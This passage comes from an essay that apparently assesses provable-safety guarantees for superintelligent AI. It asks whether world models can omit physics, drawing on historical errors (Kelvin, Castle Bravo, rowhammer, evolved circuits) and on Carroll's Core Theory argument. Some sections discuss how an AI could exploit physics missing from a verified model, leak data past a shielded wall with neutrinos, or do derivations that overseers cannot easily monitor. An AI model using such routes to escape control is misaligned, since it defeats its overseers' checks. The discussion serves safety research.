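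The damage came from his assumption that the Earth is rigid. John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, pointed this out in 1895, eight years before physicists recognised radioactivity as a source of heat. He did not expect to find a slip in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he examined the assumptions. If the interior can flow, even slowly, hot rock rises and carries heat upwards much faster than conduction does. Perry considered an Earth of radius R in which only a thin outer shell of thickness L conducts heat and the rest stays well mixed at temperature T. The heat that escapes through the shell has to come from the whole interior, so

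dT/dt = −(3κ/RL) T

With R = 6,400 kilometres, L = 50 kilometres and κ = 10⁻⁶, the interior takes more than three billion years to cool to 37% of its starting temperature. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), a version of the research for general readers, reports that the measured temperatures would then fit any age up to two or three billion years.

Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. His second letter to the journal Nature, *On the Age of the Earth* (1895), dealt with a sphere whose conductivity varies with temperature. Kelvin had experiments done on heated rock, found no support for Perry's suggestion and reduced his estimate of the Earth's age to about 24 million years. The experiments did not test whether rock can flow. Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres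 of the Earth is as rigid as steel.

Perry answered that a material can be rigid for hours and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin himself liked to demonstrate this with shoemaker's wax. He put a layer of it over corks floating on water and laid bullets on top, and within a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk. Kelvin's error about the Earth is therefore a case of omitted known physics, because he knew that an apparently solid material can flow but did not apply this to rock.

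Kelvin's range of 20 million to 400 million years for the Earth's age allowed for errors in the values he used but not in the formula itself, as with the delayed brakes in the vehicle example. England and colleagues think he became more confident because his calculations for the Earth and the Sun agreed. That agreement was a coincidence, since the calculation for the Sun left out fusion and the one for the Earth left out flowing rock. Developers who compare a world model with a second model could be misled in the same way.

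### The energy in a kilogram of matter

The most extreme error concerns how much energy people can get from matter. In 1890 a chemist would have put the limit at about 10⁷ joules per kilogram. A kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen in the right proportions releases about 1.3 × 10⁷ joules when it burns, and a kilogram of TNT releases about 4 × 10⁶.

Uranium fission releases far more energy. Each uranium-235 nucleus releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules when it splits, and a kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram would therefore release about 8 × 10¹³ joules, which is equivalent to about 19,000 tonnes of TNT and is about eight million times the chemical figure.

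Suppose that someone in 1890 had proved a building safe from any device containing a kilogram of explosive. A cautious modeller might have multiplied the chemical limit by 1,000, but the result would still have been 8,000 times too low. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative models, but a safety margin helps only if the modeller has some idea how large the error could be, and the chemistry of 1890 gave no reason to expect a factor of eight million. As with the Sun, the missing physics was nuclear, so this is also a case of a new fundamental law.

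By 1933 physicists knew much more. The neutron had been discovered the year before, and *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of a meeting in Leicester that September, treats mass and energy as convertible. Rutherford opened the discussion by reviewing 25 years of work on changing one element into another. He warned people who hoped to obtain power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

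Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* credits him with understanding better than anyone how much energy the atom contains. His judgement was reasonable for the experiments he was discussing, in which physicists fired particles at nuclei. Most of the particles missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than the reactions released.

A reaction that keeps itself going does not have this problem. The physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by reports of Rutherford's remarks, thought of one on 12 September 1933, the day after the speech. If a neutron could set off a reaction that released more neutrons, those could set off further reactions without any additional supply of energy. Rincón Educativo's *Leó Szilárd conceives the idea of the nuclear chain reaction* points out that he had this idea before fission was discovered. That discovery came in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later.

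Rutherford's mistake was mostly that he failed to recognise a consequence of known physics. Physicists in 1933 had no full theory of nuclear forces, but they knew about neutrons and the conversion of mass into energy, which was all Szilard needed to see how a chain reaction might work.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had designed the device. The laboratory's *66 years ago* gives their predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The explosion measured 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they expected.

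The bomb used a new kind of solid fuel containing lithium, and the designers underestimated how much this fuel would add to the explosion. They had counted mainly on one form of lithium, which made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel, but the other form also contributed a great deal. The case counts as omitted known physics because explaining the larger explosion required no new law. By 1954 physicists routinely studied how neutrons react with light elements, and better measurements could have corrected the model before the test.

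An error of a factor of two and a half is much smaller than one of eight million, but it was still too large for the safety precautions. Even if the planners had doubled the original prediction of about 6 megatons, they would have prepared for 12 megatons when the actual yield was about 15. Brookings reports that fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles and overexposed an estimated 665 inhabitants of the Marshall Islands to radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away, and one of the 23 crew members died.

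### Memory cells that disturb one another

The assumption that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them can fail even without a cosmic ray. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and manufacturers have packed the cells closer together over time. In many chips, heavy use of some cells disturbs the charge in their neighbours and can change the bits stored there. In 2014 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later a team at Google showed that a hostile program could use these errors to take control of a computer.

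Suppose a verified operating system runs on one of these chips, and its developers have proved that no program can write to another program's memory. A hostile program that uses only its own memory, as the proof allows, can still change another program's data, and a single changed bit is enough to break the guarantee.

Engineers had known for decades that memory cells can interfere with one another, so this is another case where the physics left out was already known. The proof leaves out the interference because it describes memory as a list of ones and zeros, a simplification that makes proofs about large programs feasible. Quantum cryptography equipment has also failed because real light detectors do not behave exactly as its security proofs assume.

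### Circuits from blind search

In the memory attacks, people who understood the hardware found and exploited the weakness. Two experiments with evolved circuits show that an evolutionary search can also exploit physics missing from a model, without understanding anything.

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran the first in 1996 and described it in detail in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a chip whose cells can be rewired by software, and confined the search to a block of 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified how these cells were connected and what each one did. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made the task easy. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast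 to time the tones directly, and many people thought the task was impossible.

A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. The next generation consisted of the best string and 49 new ones, which the algorithm made by recombining high-scoring strings and changing a few bits at random.

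None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 3,500 the best one worked almost perfectly, and by about generation 4,100 its remaining occasional errors had disappeared. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials. During the run, the chip produced signals that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The chip's designers meant each cell to handle only ones and zeros, but the successful circuits also used the voltages in between.

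Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that could carry a signal to the output, which left about half of the circuit. Next he held the outputs of individual cells constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. Some cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant. He thought they might be affecting their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

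The circuit diagram is enough to prove that such a cell cannot affect the output, because no path connects the two. The proof is valid for the diagram, but its conclusion was false for the physical chip. Another guarantee about the same chip did hold. Its internal connections carry signals in only one direction, so no arrangement of cells can join two outputs and damage the device. Thompson could therefore safely let the algorithm try any arrangement.

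In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also working at Sussex, described a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. The search could connect transistors through programmable switches. Some of the circuits it found scored well without generating any signal. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. A model of the board would have included the transistors and switches, but probably not the computers in the same room.

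Both experiments exploited known physics that had been left out of the circuit diagram, since electrical coupling and radio had been textbook subjects long before. Neither algorithm contained any description of these effects, but both tested circuits on real hardware and kept whatever raised the score, including effects missing from the diagram. A search run entirely inside a digital simulation could not have found them.

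Blind search can build on an effect only if a weak version of that effect already improves the score. In Thompson's earlier attempts, the score depended only on whether the output counted as a one or a zero, and the search failed. A scientist does not have this limitation. Szilard could reason about a chain reaction before anyone had produced even a weak one.

### What the record supports

| Case | Size of the error | Kind of missing physics |
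|---|---|---|
| Kelvin's limits on the age of the Sun | Too low by a factor of 9 to 46 | New fundamental law |
| Chemical limit on energy per kilogram | Too low by a factor of about 8 million | New fundamental law |
| Rutherford on atomic power | "Moonshine" nine years before the first reactor | Mostly unrecognised consequence |
| Kelvin's upper limit on the age of the Earth | Too low by a factor of 11 | Omitted known physics |
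| Castle Bravo | Too low by a factor of about 2.5 | Omitted known physics |
| Disturbed memory cells | Bits change where the proof allows no change | Omitted known physics |
| Thompson's circuit | Cells with no path to the output affect it | Omitted known physics |
| Bird and Layzell's radio | The signal comes from outside the circuit | Omitted known physics |

Five of the eight cases involve omitted known physics, two involve a new fundamental law, and one involves mostly an unrecognised consequence. The two cases of a new law are not independent, because the discovery of nuclear energy overturned both calculations. Both date from the nineteenth century, when some physicists thought their subject was nearly complete.

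These numbers can't be used to estimate how often calculations fail, because the cases on the list were chosen for their failures. An estimate would also require counting the calculations that succeeded, including those behind ordinary bridges, aircraft and power stations, and nobody has done this. The list also doesn't show which kind of failure is most common, since historians and engineers are more likely to record dramatic mistakes than dull ones.

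The cases show that the objection's fourth premise, that nature may allow a harmful effect the model excludes, describes something that has already happened. They only partly support the fifth premise, about a superintelligence that finds and uses such an effect. Simple algorithms have exploited known physics that a model left out, and a more capable system could presumably do so with far fewer trials. But no automated search in the eight cases exploited a new fundamental law. People learned to use only one such law on the list, the physics of the nucleus, and that took 46 years of experiments, from the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 to the first reactor in 1942.

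## Could undiscovered laws matter at energies people can reach?

The nineteenth-century limits on the Sun's age and on the energy in matter were wrong because nobody knew what atoms contain. Physicists have since taken atoms apart, and some think ordinary matter holds no comparable surprises. Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) argues that we have good reason to believe we know all the laws of physics underlying everyday life. If he is right, a new fundamental law could not invalidate a proof about an ordinary machine in ordinary conditions.

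The laws he means are the Core Theory, a name that comes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It combines the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll expects physicists to find more particles and forces, and he does not think that knowing the laws explains psychology or economics. His argument has six steps:

1. The laws behind everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
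2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment so far in everyday conditions.
3. It could be wrong there in only two ways. The known fields might behave differently from what its equations predict, or there might be additional fields.
4. A difference in behaviour large enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective theories, and experiments also limit it.
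5. Experiments show that any additional field is too heavy, too weakly coupled to ordinary matter or too rare to matter.
6. We therefore have good reason to believe that we know these laws completely.

### Equations with a built-in limit

A quantum field theory treats each kind of particle as a ripple in a field that fills space. Holstein's *Introduction to Effective Field Theory* describes an effective field theory as one that is consistent but valid only in a limited range of energies.

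His simple example is the blue sky. A photon of visible light carries 2 to 3 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Exciting the electrons in an air molecule takes roughly 10 eV. Visible light therefore cannot reveal the molecule's inner structure. To predict how the molecule scatters this light, physicists need only one number, which measures how easily an electric field displaces the electrons. The scattering grows with the fourth power of the light's frequency, so blue light scatters more than red. Anyone who uses this formula knows that it will fail as the photon energy approaches 10 eV.

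Particle physicists are in a similar position, since nobody knows what happens at the highest energies. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson showed that they can do without this knowledge. They choose a cutoff energy Λ, above the energies they care about, and everything that happens above Λ affects the low-energy equations only by changing their coefficients. For a single field φ, the potential energy is

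V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particle and the c's are plain numbers. The series never ends, but the later terms hardly matter at an energy E well below Λ, as long as the c's are not enormous. The φ⁶ term, for example, shrinks in proportion to (E/Λ)². Carroll expects the c's to be around 1 because they are in the cases physicists can calculate, but he does not claim a general proof.

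What matters is the energy of each particle, not of the whole object. Carroll gives these figures:

| Process or limit | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Carroll's upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
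| Cutoff up to which experiments have tested the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva collides protons at about 10¹³ eV, but each proton's energy is spread among its many constituents, so Carroll counts only energies up to 10¹¹ eV as thoroughly explored. This is still 100 times his everyday limit of 10⁹ eV. With Λ = 10¹¹ eV, the factor (E/Λ)² is 1/10,000 at the everyday limit and 10⁻²⁰ for a chemical reaction at 10 eV.

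### Particles that colliders would have produced

An undiscovered particle X that affects ordinary matter must interact with electrons or with the quarks inside atomic nuclei. In a quantum field theory, the strength with which an X deflects an electron also determines how often an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate to produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists call this relation crossing symmetry. If X particles deflected electrons noticeably, colliders would have been producing them for decades.

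Physicists tested this at the collider before the LHC using the Z boson, a heavy particle that helps carry the weak nuclear force. The more kinds of light particle a Z can decay into, the faster it decays. Physicists express the measured rate as a number of neutrino types, and the result was 2.9840 ± 0.0082, close to the three in the Core Theory. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interacts with known matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so rarely that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one interacts with an atom in their body.

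Particles heavier than about 10¹¹ eV may be beyond the reach of colliders, but they must be rare if they are stable. Astronomers know roughly how much unseen matter the Solar System can contain, and that limit allows at most three particles of that mass per litre of space. By comparison, a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules.

### Limits on new forces

Very light particles could escape these searches if each one interacted too weakly to detect, but together they could still produce a force. Gravity works this way, since nobody has detected a single graviton. Physicists usually describe a possible new force as a correction to the gravitational energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

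V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) (1 + αe^(−r/λ))

G is Newton's gravitational constant, α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ is the force's range, the distance beyond which the force fades. The heavier the particle that carries the force, the shorter the range. A particle with a mass of 0.02 eV gives a range of about 10 micrometres, roughly the size of a human cell.

The classic instrument for such searches is the torsion balance, a weight hanging from a thin fibre that twists when a nearby mass attracts the weight. A group at the University of Washington has brought the weight and the attracting mass within 52 micrometres of each other. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) compares these results with those from colliders, neutron beams and measurements of the tiny forces between metal surfaces. *Dark Matter* (2024) adds limits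 from the Moon's orbit, which astronomers track with lasers.

| Range of the force | Strongest new force still allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 10⁻¹⁰ of gravity | *Dark Matter* |
| About 1 centimetre | 10⁻⁴ of gravity | Murata and colleagues |
| 100 micrometres | About as strong as gravity | Carroll |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism | Carroll |
| 0.1 nanometres, the size of an atom | 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism | Carroll |

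Gravity between small objects is so weak that even a force a billion times stronger would be tiny. Between two specks of silicon, each a micrometre across and almost touching, the largest new force allowed would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ newtons, nearly 100,000 times less than the weight of either speck. Stray electric forces make such an effect hard to measure, and they would also overwhelm it in a working chip.

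Physicists have searched intensively at these distances because some theories with extra dimensions of space predict that gravity becomes much stronger there. For two extra dimensions, Murata and colleagues report that the upper limit on the distance at which this could begin has fallen from 23 to 4 micrometres within a decade. No experiment they review has established a departure from Newton's law.

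### The anomalies of 2025 and 2026

The best-known hint of a new particle came from the muon, a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron. A muon's magnetism depends slightly on every kind of particle, including any undiscovered ones. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a value about 3.5 standard deviations from the Standard Model's prediction.

*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes the more precise experiment that followed at Fermilab, near Chicago. The world average for the muon's anomalous magnetic moment is now 0.001165920715, with an uncertainty of 145 in the last three digits. Theorists' 2025 prediction is 0.00116592033, with an uncertainty of 62 in the last two. The values differ by only about 0.6 standard deviations.

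The measurement hardly changed. Theory came to agree with it after physicists replaced one input based on collision data with supercomputer calculations of the strong nuclear force. The matter is not fully settled, because different sets of collision data disagree with one another. Even if a new heavy particle does affect muons, in most models it would affect electrons about 43,000 times less, and everyday matter contains electrons rather than muons.

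Dark matter is much stronger evidence that the Core Theory is incomplete. Galaxies move as if they contained a great deal of unseen mass, and no known particle accounts for it. But at dark matter's estimated density near the Sun, the Earth contains only about half a kilogram of it at any moment. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025) notes that no single effective theory covers all the models of dark matter that physicists have proposed.

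Dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, is even less dense, with about 6 milligrams in a volume the size of the Earth. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy has weakened over time. The statistical significance was 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the researchers included, short of the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery. Confirmation would change cosmology but not how a chip or a brake works.

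### Laws and their consequences

Dalrymple and colleagues cite Carroll to support their most ambitious world models, which are based on fundamental physics. They say there is good reason to believe that our best theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. Their requirement that the system stay within the known domain matters more for a superintelligence, because the guarantee would also have to cover future machines and whatever they build.

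Omohundro went further in a 2024 exchange with critics of provable safety. One critic had objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that we do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, citing Carroll's paper and its limits on energy and gravity. This overstates Carroll's conclusion, since Carroll leaves the most fundamental level open and says he has not proved anything, even about everyday life.

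Another critic offered to bet at high odds that at least one common experience depends on physics we do not yet understand. The critic argued that nobody can calculate everyday phenomena directly from quantum field theory, so nobody would notice if turbulence or some industrial process contradicted it. For example, someone who knew the theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms of ice that appear under pressure.

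A defender of Carroll answered that a computer of unlimited power, given only the Core Theory, would calculate the correct freezing point of water. The weak force and gravity have no noticeable effect on freezing, and the strong force matters only because it holds nuclei together. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which physicists describe with quantum electrodynamics. Two very different measurements of this theory's central constant agree to about one part in 100 million. The theory also predicts the light from helium atoms to within a few parts per million.

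The critic could still doubt that a theory tested on single atoms works for a glass of water. The defender pointed to calculations that derive the properties of materials from basic physics without adjustable numbers. Researchers might choose their approximations to get the right answers, but one well-known error suggests that they generally don't. For decades, the standard method underestimated the energy needed to free electrons in semiconductors. Researchers knew this but did not accept corrections that merely produced the right figure.

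The defender and the critic are largely addressing different questions, so both can be right. The defender's claim is about whether the laws are complete, while the critic's example of ice is about whether people can work out what the laws imply. The defender even agreed that formal verification of such complicated systems is probably not feasible. Of the kinds of missing physics, Carroll's argument concerns new fundamental laws, while the forms of ice would be unrecognised consequences to someone who knew only the equations.

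They did disagree about whether an unknown law could go unnoticed in complicated matter. A reader of Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* raised the same possibility, suggesting that physicists who had never discovered quantum mechanics could have studied photosynthesis and thought it was merely too complicated to explain with the laws they had.

The answer depends on whether large collections of particles obey any laws beyond those of their parts. *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2020) distinguishes weak emergence, where the properties of the whole follow in principle from its constituents, from strong emergence, where some do not, and defends weak emergence against the cosmologist George Ellis. If weak emergence is true, precise tests on atoms also constrain the laws for water. Most physicists would probably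 accept weak emergence, but nobody has checked it by deriving the properties of a living cell from the Core Theory.

### What Carroll has to assume

Carroll's argument starts from the claim that a quantum field theory describes the everyday world. He bases this on a result by the physicist Steven Weinberg. In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg says he thinks it very likely that any quantum theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys special relativity, at least approximately, and if experiments far apart do not influence each other. Even a theory of strings or of grainy space would then reduce to fields at low energies. Weinberg called the result a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

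Other writers have questioned this assumption. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) says that an effective theory captures every influence of high-energy physics only if the system is a quantum field. *On the eve of the LHC* (2008) argues that the separation between low and high energies rests on the observed success of the Standard Model, is not guaranteed by theory, and could break down. The LHC has since tested that model for years without establishing a breakdown, so the observational support is stronger now than in 2008.

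Carroll lists several ways in which his conclusion could fail. The most relevant here is a force that depends on how particles are arranged. In an effective field theory, the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its particles, so experimenters can test for new forces with lumps of metal. If this rule failed, the same particles might produce a force when they form a brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. As far as Carroll knows, nobody has investigated this possibility carefully, and he sees little reason to. Nothing suggests that such forces exist, but if they did, a superintelligence that could test many unusual arrangements of matter would be better able to find one than a physicist with a torsion balance.

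### Earlier claims that physics was complete

In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Physicists discovered X-rays in 1895, radioactivity in 1896 and the electron in 1897, and by 1905 they had the beginnings of quantum theory and relativity.

Michelson's example is a reason for caution, but his position was weaker than Carroll's. The physics of 1894 could not explain everyday phenomena such as why the Sun shines, why hot iron glows red or why each chemical element gives off its own colours of light. No everyday phenomenon is known to conflict with the Core Theory. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), Wilczek says experimenters have tested its equations more accurately, and in more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

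The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws a more general lesson from the history of science. In 2006 he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they had not thought of the alternative that later replaced it, although the evidence they had supported the alternative just as well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows why it matters. The probability of a theory T given evidence E is

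P(T | E) = P(E | T)P(T) / [P(E | T)P(T) + P(E | T₁)P(T₁) + P(E | T₂)P(T₂) + …]

where T₁, T₂ and so on are the rival theories. As *Kant, Schlick and Friedman on Space, Time and Gravity* (2018) points out, these include rivals that nobody has thought of, so nobody can complete the sum. More data of the same kind may not help. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) observes that the data supporting a known theory would support any such rival as well.

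Particle physicists can reduce this problem by listing possible theories systematically. In the late 1930s they classified the equations consistent with special relativity by the mass and spin of the particles, and general relativity turned out to fit the entry for massless particles of spin 2. Such a list makes physicists less likely to overlook a theory within the framework but does not cover theories outside it.

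Carroll can also reply, as Michelson could not, that the equations of an effective theory indicate that its errors grow with energy, so physicists know where to look for them. Newton's law of gravity gives no indication of where it stops working. It might have failed for strong gravity, very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and only experiments could show which. Observations of Mercury's orbit revealed that it fails for strong gravity.

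This is a substantial improvement, but it does not fully answer Stanford. The prediction about where errors will appear relies on quantum mechanics, relativity and locality, and an unconceived theory might violate one of them. Any such theory would still have to reproduce the many results that the Core Theory gets right, so its new effects would have to appear in conditions nobody has tested, including arrangements of matter nobody has made.

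### Conditions that a capable system might create

Engineers can do things that fall outside everyday life. Another reader of *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* objected that everyday life in the future may include devices that couple exotic phenomena to familiar fields. A third gave the example of a physicist who drinks a beer to celebrate the discovery of a new particle. The particle interacts far too weakly to move the glass itself, but a detector amplifies its effect enough for the physicist to respond to it.

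Sending messages with weakly interacting particles takes a lot of equipment. In 2012 scientists at Fermilab used a beam of neutrinos to send a one-word message through 240 metres of rock. They needed a large particle accelerator and a detector weighing many tonnes, and they could send only about a tenth of a bit per second. An AI system behind a wall that blocks every electrical signal could in principle leak information in this way, but the equipment would be very hard to hide. Using a particle that interacts even more weakly would generally require still larger equipment.

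Carroll thinks the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a technological use was arguably the pion, in 1947. He says the particles that remain to be found either take accelerators costing billions of dollars to produce and decay almost at once, or barely interact with matter. Greater intelligence would not make them interact more strongly, but it might lead to better detectors or cheaper accelerators.

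Energies above 10¹¹ eV are also possible. A few cosmic rays reach Earth with more than 10²⁰ eV. When one of these hits a proton in the air, the energy available to make new particles is more than 30 times that of a collision at the LHC. Such collisions have happened for billions of years without destroying the planet, which is good evidence that isolated ones are harmless. It is weaker evidence that a machine producing many of them in one place for a purpose would be harmless.

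Undiscovered particles that are merely rare are harder to dismiss as a risk than those that interact weakly. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, which would make protons decay on contact and would be far too heavy for any existing accelerator to produce. Nobody has found one. Carroll sets such particles aside because they would be too rare to matter in everyday life, but his argument does not rule out that someone could collect them.

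Known laws can have unrecognised consequences even if none of these conditions holds. Carroll's everyday limit of 10⁹ eV is high enough to include nuclear reactions, so even a hydrogen bomb involves only energies at which he considers the laws known. The equations of the Core Theory fit on a few lines, but today's supercomputers cannot use them to calculate the structure of an oxygen nucleus from its quarks. A superintelligence could therefore discover a great deal about matter that people do not know without finding any new laws.

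## Could a superintelligence find new laws before the verifier does?

An AI system can deliberately exploit new physics only if it knows something about nature that the people who wrote its world model do not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, argues in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that such a system could get far ahead of us on very little evidence.

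### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140. Stars flicker one at a time, once a second, and transmit about half a megabyte of data that encodes a picture of another universe. A new picture arrives every ten years, and by the third, humanity has worked out most of that universe's laws of motion.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", although it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that each additional bit of data eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. But at that rate, twenty bits could single out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

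titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that most of those bits carry no information about gravity. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on also contains a great many bits.

Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second and someone drops the apple at the first frame. The apple falls 0.5 centimetres by the second frame and another 1.7 by the third, so it is speeding up. But a parabola fits any three points, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame.

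Even a long video would not reveal why the apple falls. The ground might pull equally on everything, the apple might carry an unseen charge, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton, because they do not visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze.

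The video would not show how gravity weakens with distance either. Under Newton's inverse-square law, gravity is three parts in ten million weaker one metre above the ground than at the ground. Under an inverse-cube law it would be five parts in ten million weaker, and no webcam footage is precise enough to distinguish the two.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, where the same data fit several theories that disagree about things nobody has observed. More data of the same kind would not help, because Bayes' rule leaves the AI's relative confidence in two theories unchanged when they predict the data equally well. The AI then has to rely on a prior preference, such as one for simpler theories, which titotal argues would count against general relativity. To find the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that favours Einstein over Newton, astronomers had to measure an effect of about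 a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal's sample pictures, of an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made by software that used neither theory.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky claims that the AI would think of general relativity, while titotal mainly argues that it would have no good reason to believe it. The spaceship example fits both views. Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that gravity and acceleration feel the same, and an AI might reach it the same way, but nothing in the video would support general relativity over rival theories.

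To break a safety proof on purpose, an AI has to predict the new effect well enough to use it, which takes more than a hypothesis. Still, a good list of hypotheses would help it choose which experiments to do. titotal agrees that an AI could have worked out the known laws from the same experiments much faster than people did, and that no real system would have only a few frames to work with. A real system would start with everything physicists have published.

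### Reanalysis, derivation and experiment

An AI that starts from published physics could learn more in three ways.

| Route | What the AI needs | What it could find | What overseers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysing existing data | Stored measurements and computing power | Any effect that an instrument has already recorded | The files it reads and the computing power it uses |
| Deriving consequences of known laws | Computing power | Unrecognised consequences, but no new fundamental law | The computing power it uses |
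| Doing new experiments | Equipment, materials and access to the results | Any kind of missing physics within the equipment's reach | Purchases, electricity use and the equipment itself |

Reanalyzing existing data can be very productive. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold and similar systems surpassed the best human scientists by training on publicly available data. But protein shapes follow from known laws. Data can reveal a new law only if some instrument has picked up its effects, and most existing measurements come from conditions in which the Core Theory works.

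The humans in Yudkowsky's story use all three routes. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. They simulate the aliens' chemistry, then run an experiment that looks like an ordinary purchase by paying an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. An AI might also experiment on equipment it already controls, as Thompson's genetic algorithm did with a single chip.

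A new fundamental law would probably be harder to find this way. If Carroll is right that undiscovered particles either take enormous accelerators to produce or barely interact with matter, the AI would need equipment that is hard to hide. Overseers who recorded every measurement would have the data as soon as the AI did, though they might take longer to understand it. Derivation is much harder to monitor, because a calculation about new physics looks like any other calculation from outside. Derivation is also the area where AI had made the most progress by late 2026.

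### What AI had found in physics by late 2026

Programs have been recovering known laws from data for decades. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) traces this work from the early program BACON to AI Feynman, which recovered equations that appear in the Feynman Lectures on Physics. According to *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of the field, AI-Newton derived Newton's laws and conservation principles without being given any equations. People already know the laws in such tests, so they can easily check a program's results, but a success adds nothing new to physics.

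The closest real counterpart to the falling apple is a system that looks for equations in raw video. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, call this a formidable challenge for machines because most pixels carry little or no physical meaning. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tests whether language models can work out altered laws by exploring. It grades them separately on identifying the law and on having evidence that supports it, so a lucky guess can earn the first mark without the second. That distinction is roughly the difference between Yudkowsky's claim and titotal's.

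Physicists at Emory University used AI to study a system they did not fully understand. The Ukrainian technology site ITC reports that they filmed plastic dust moving through a plasma (an electrically charged gas) and trained a neural network on the particles' paths, with some physics built in, including gravity and drag. The network described the forces between particles with 99% accuracy. A particle in front attracts the one behind it, while the one behind repels the one in front. Physicists had expected this asymmetry but had never modelled it.

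The network's results also corrected two standard assumptions, about how a particle's charge depends on its size and how the force fades with distance. People designed and ran the experiment. The unusual forces come from the surrounding plasma, so they are a previously unrecognised consequence of known laws.

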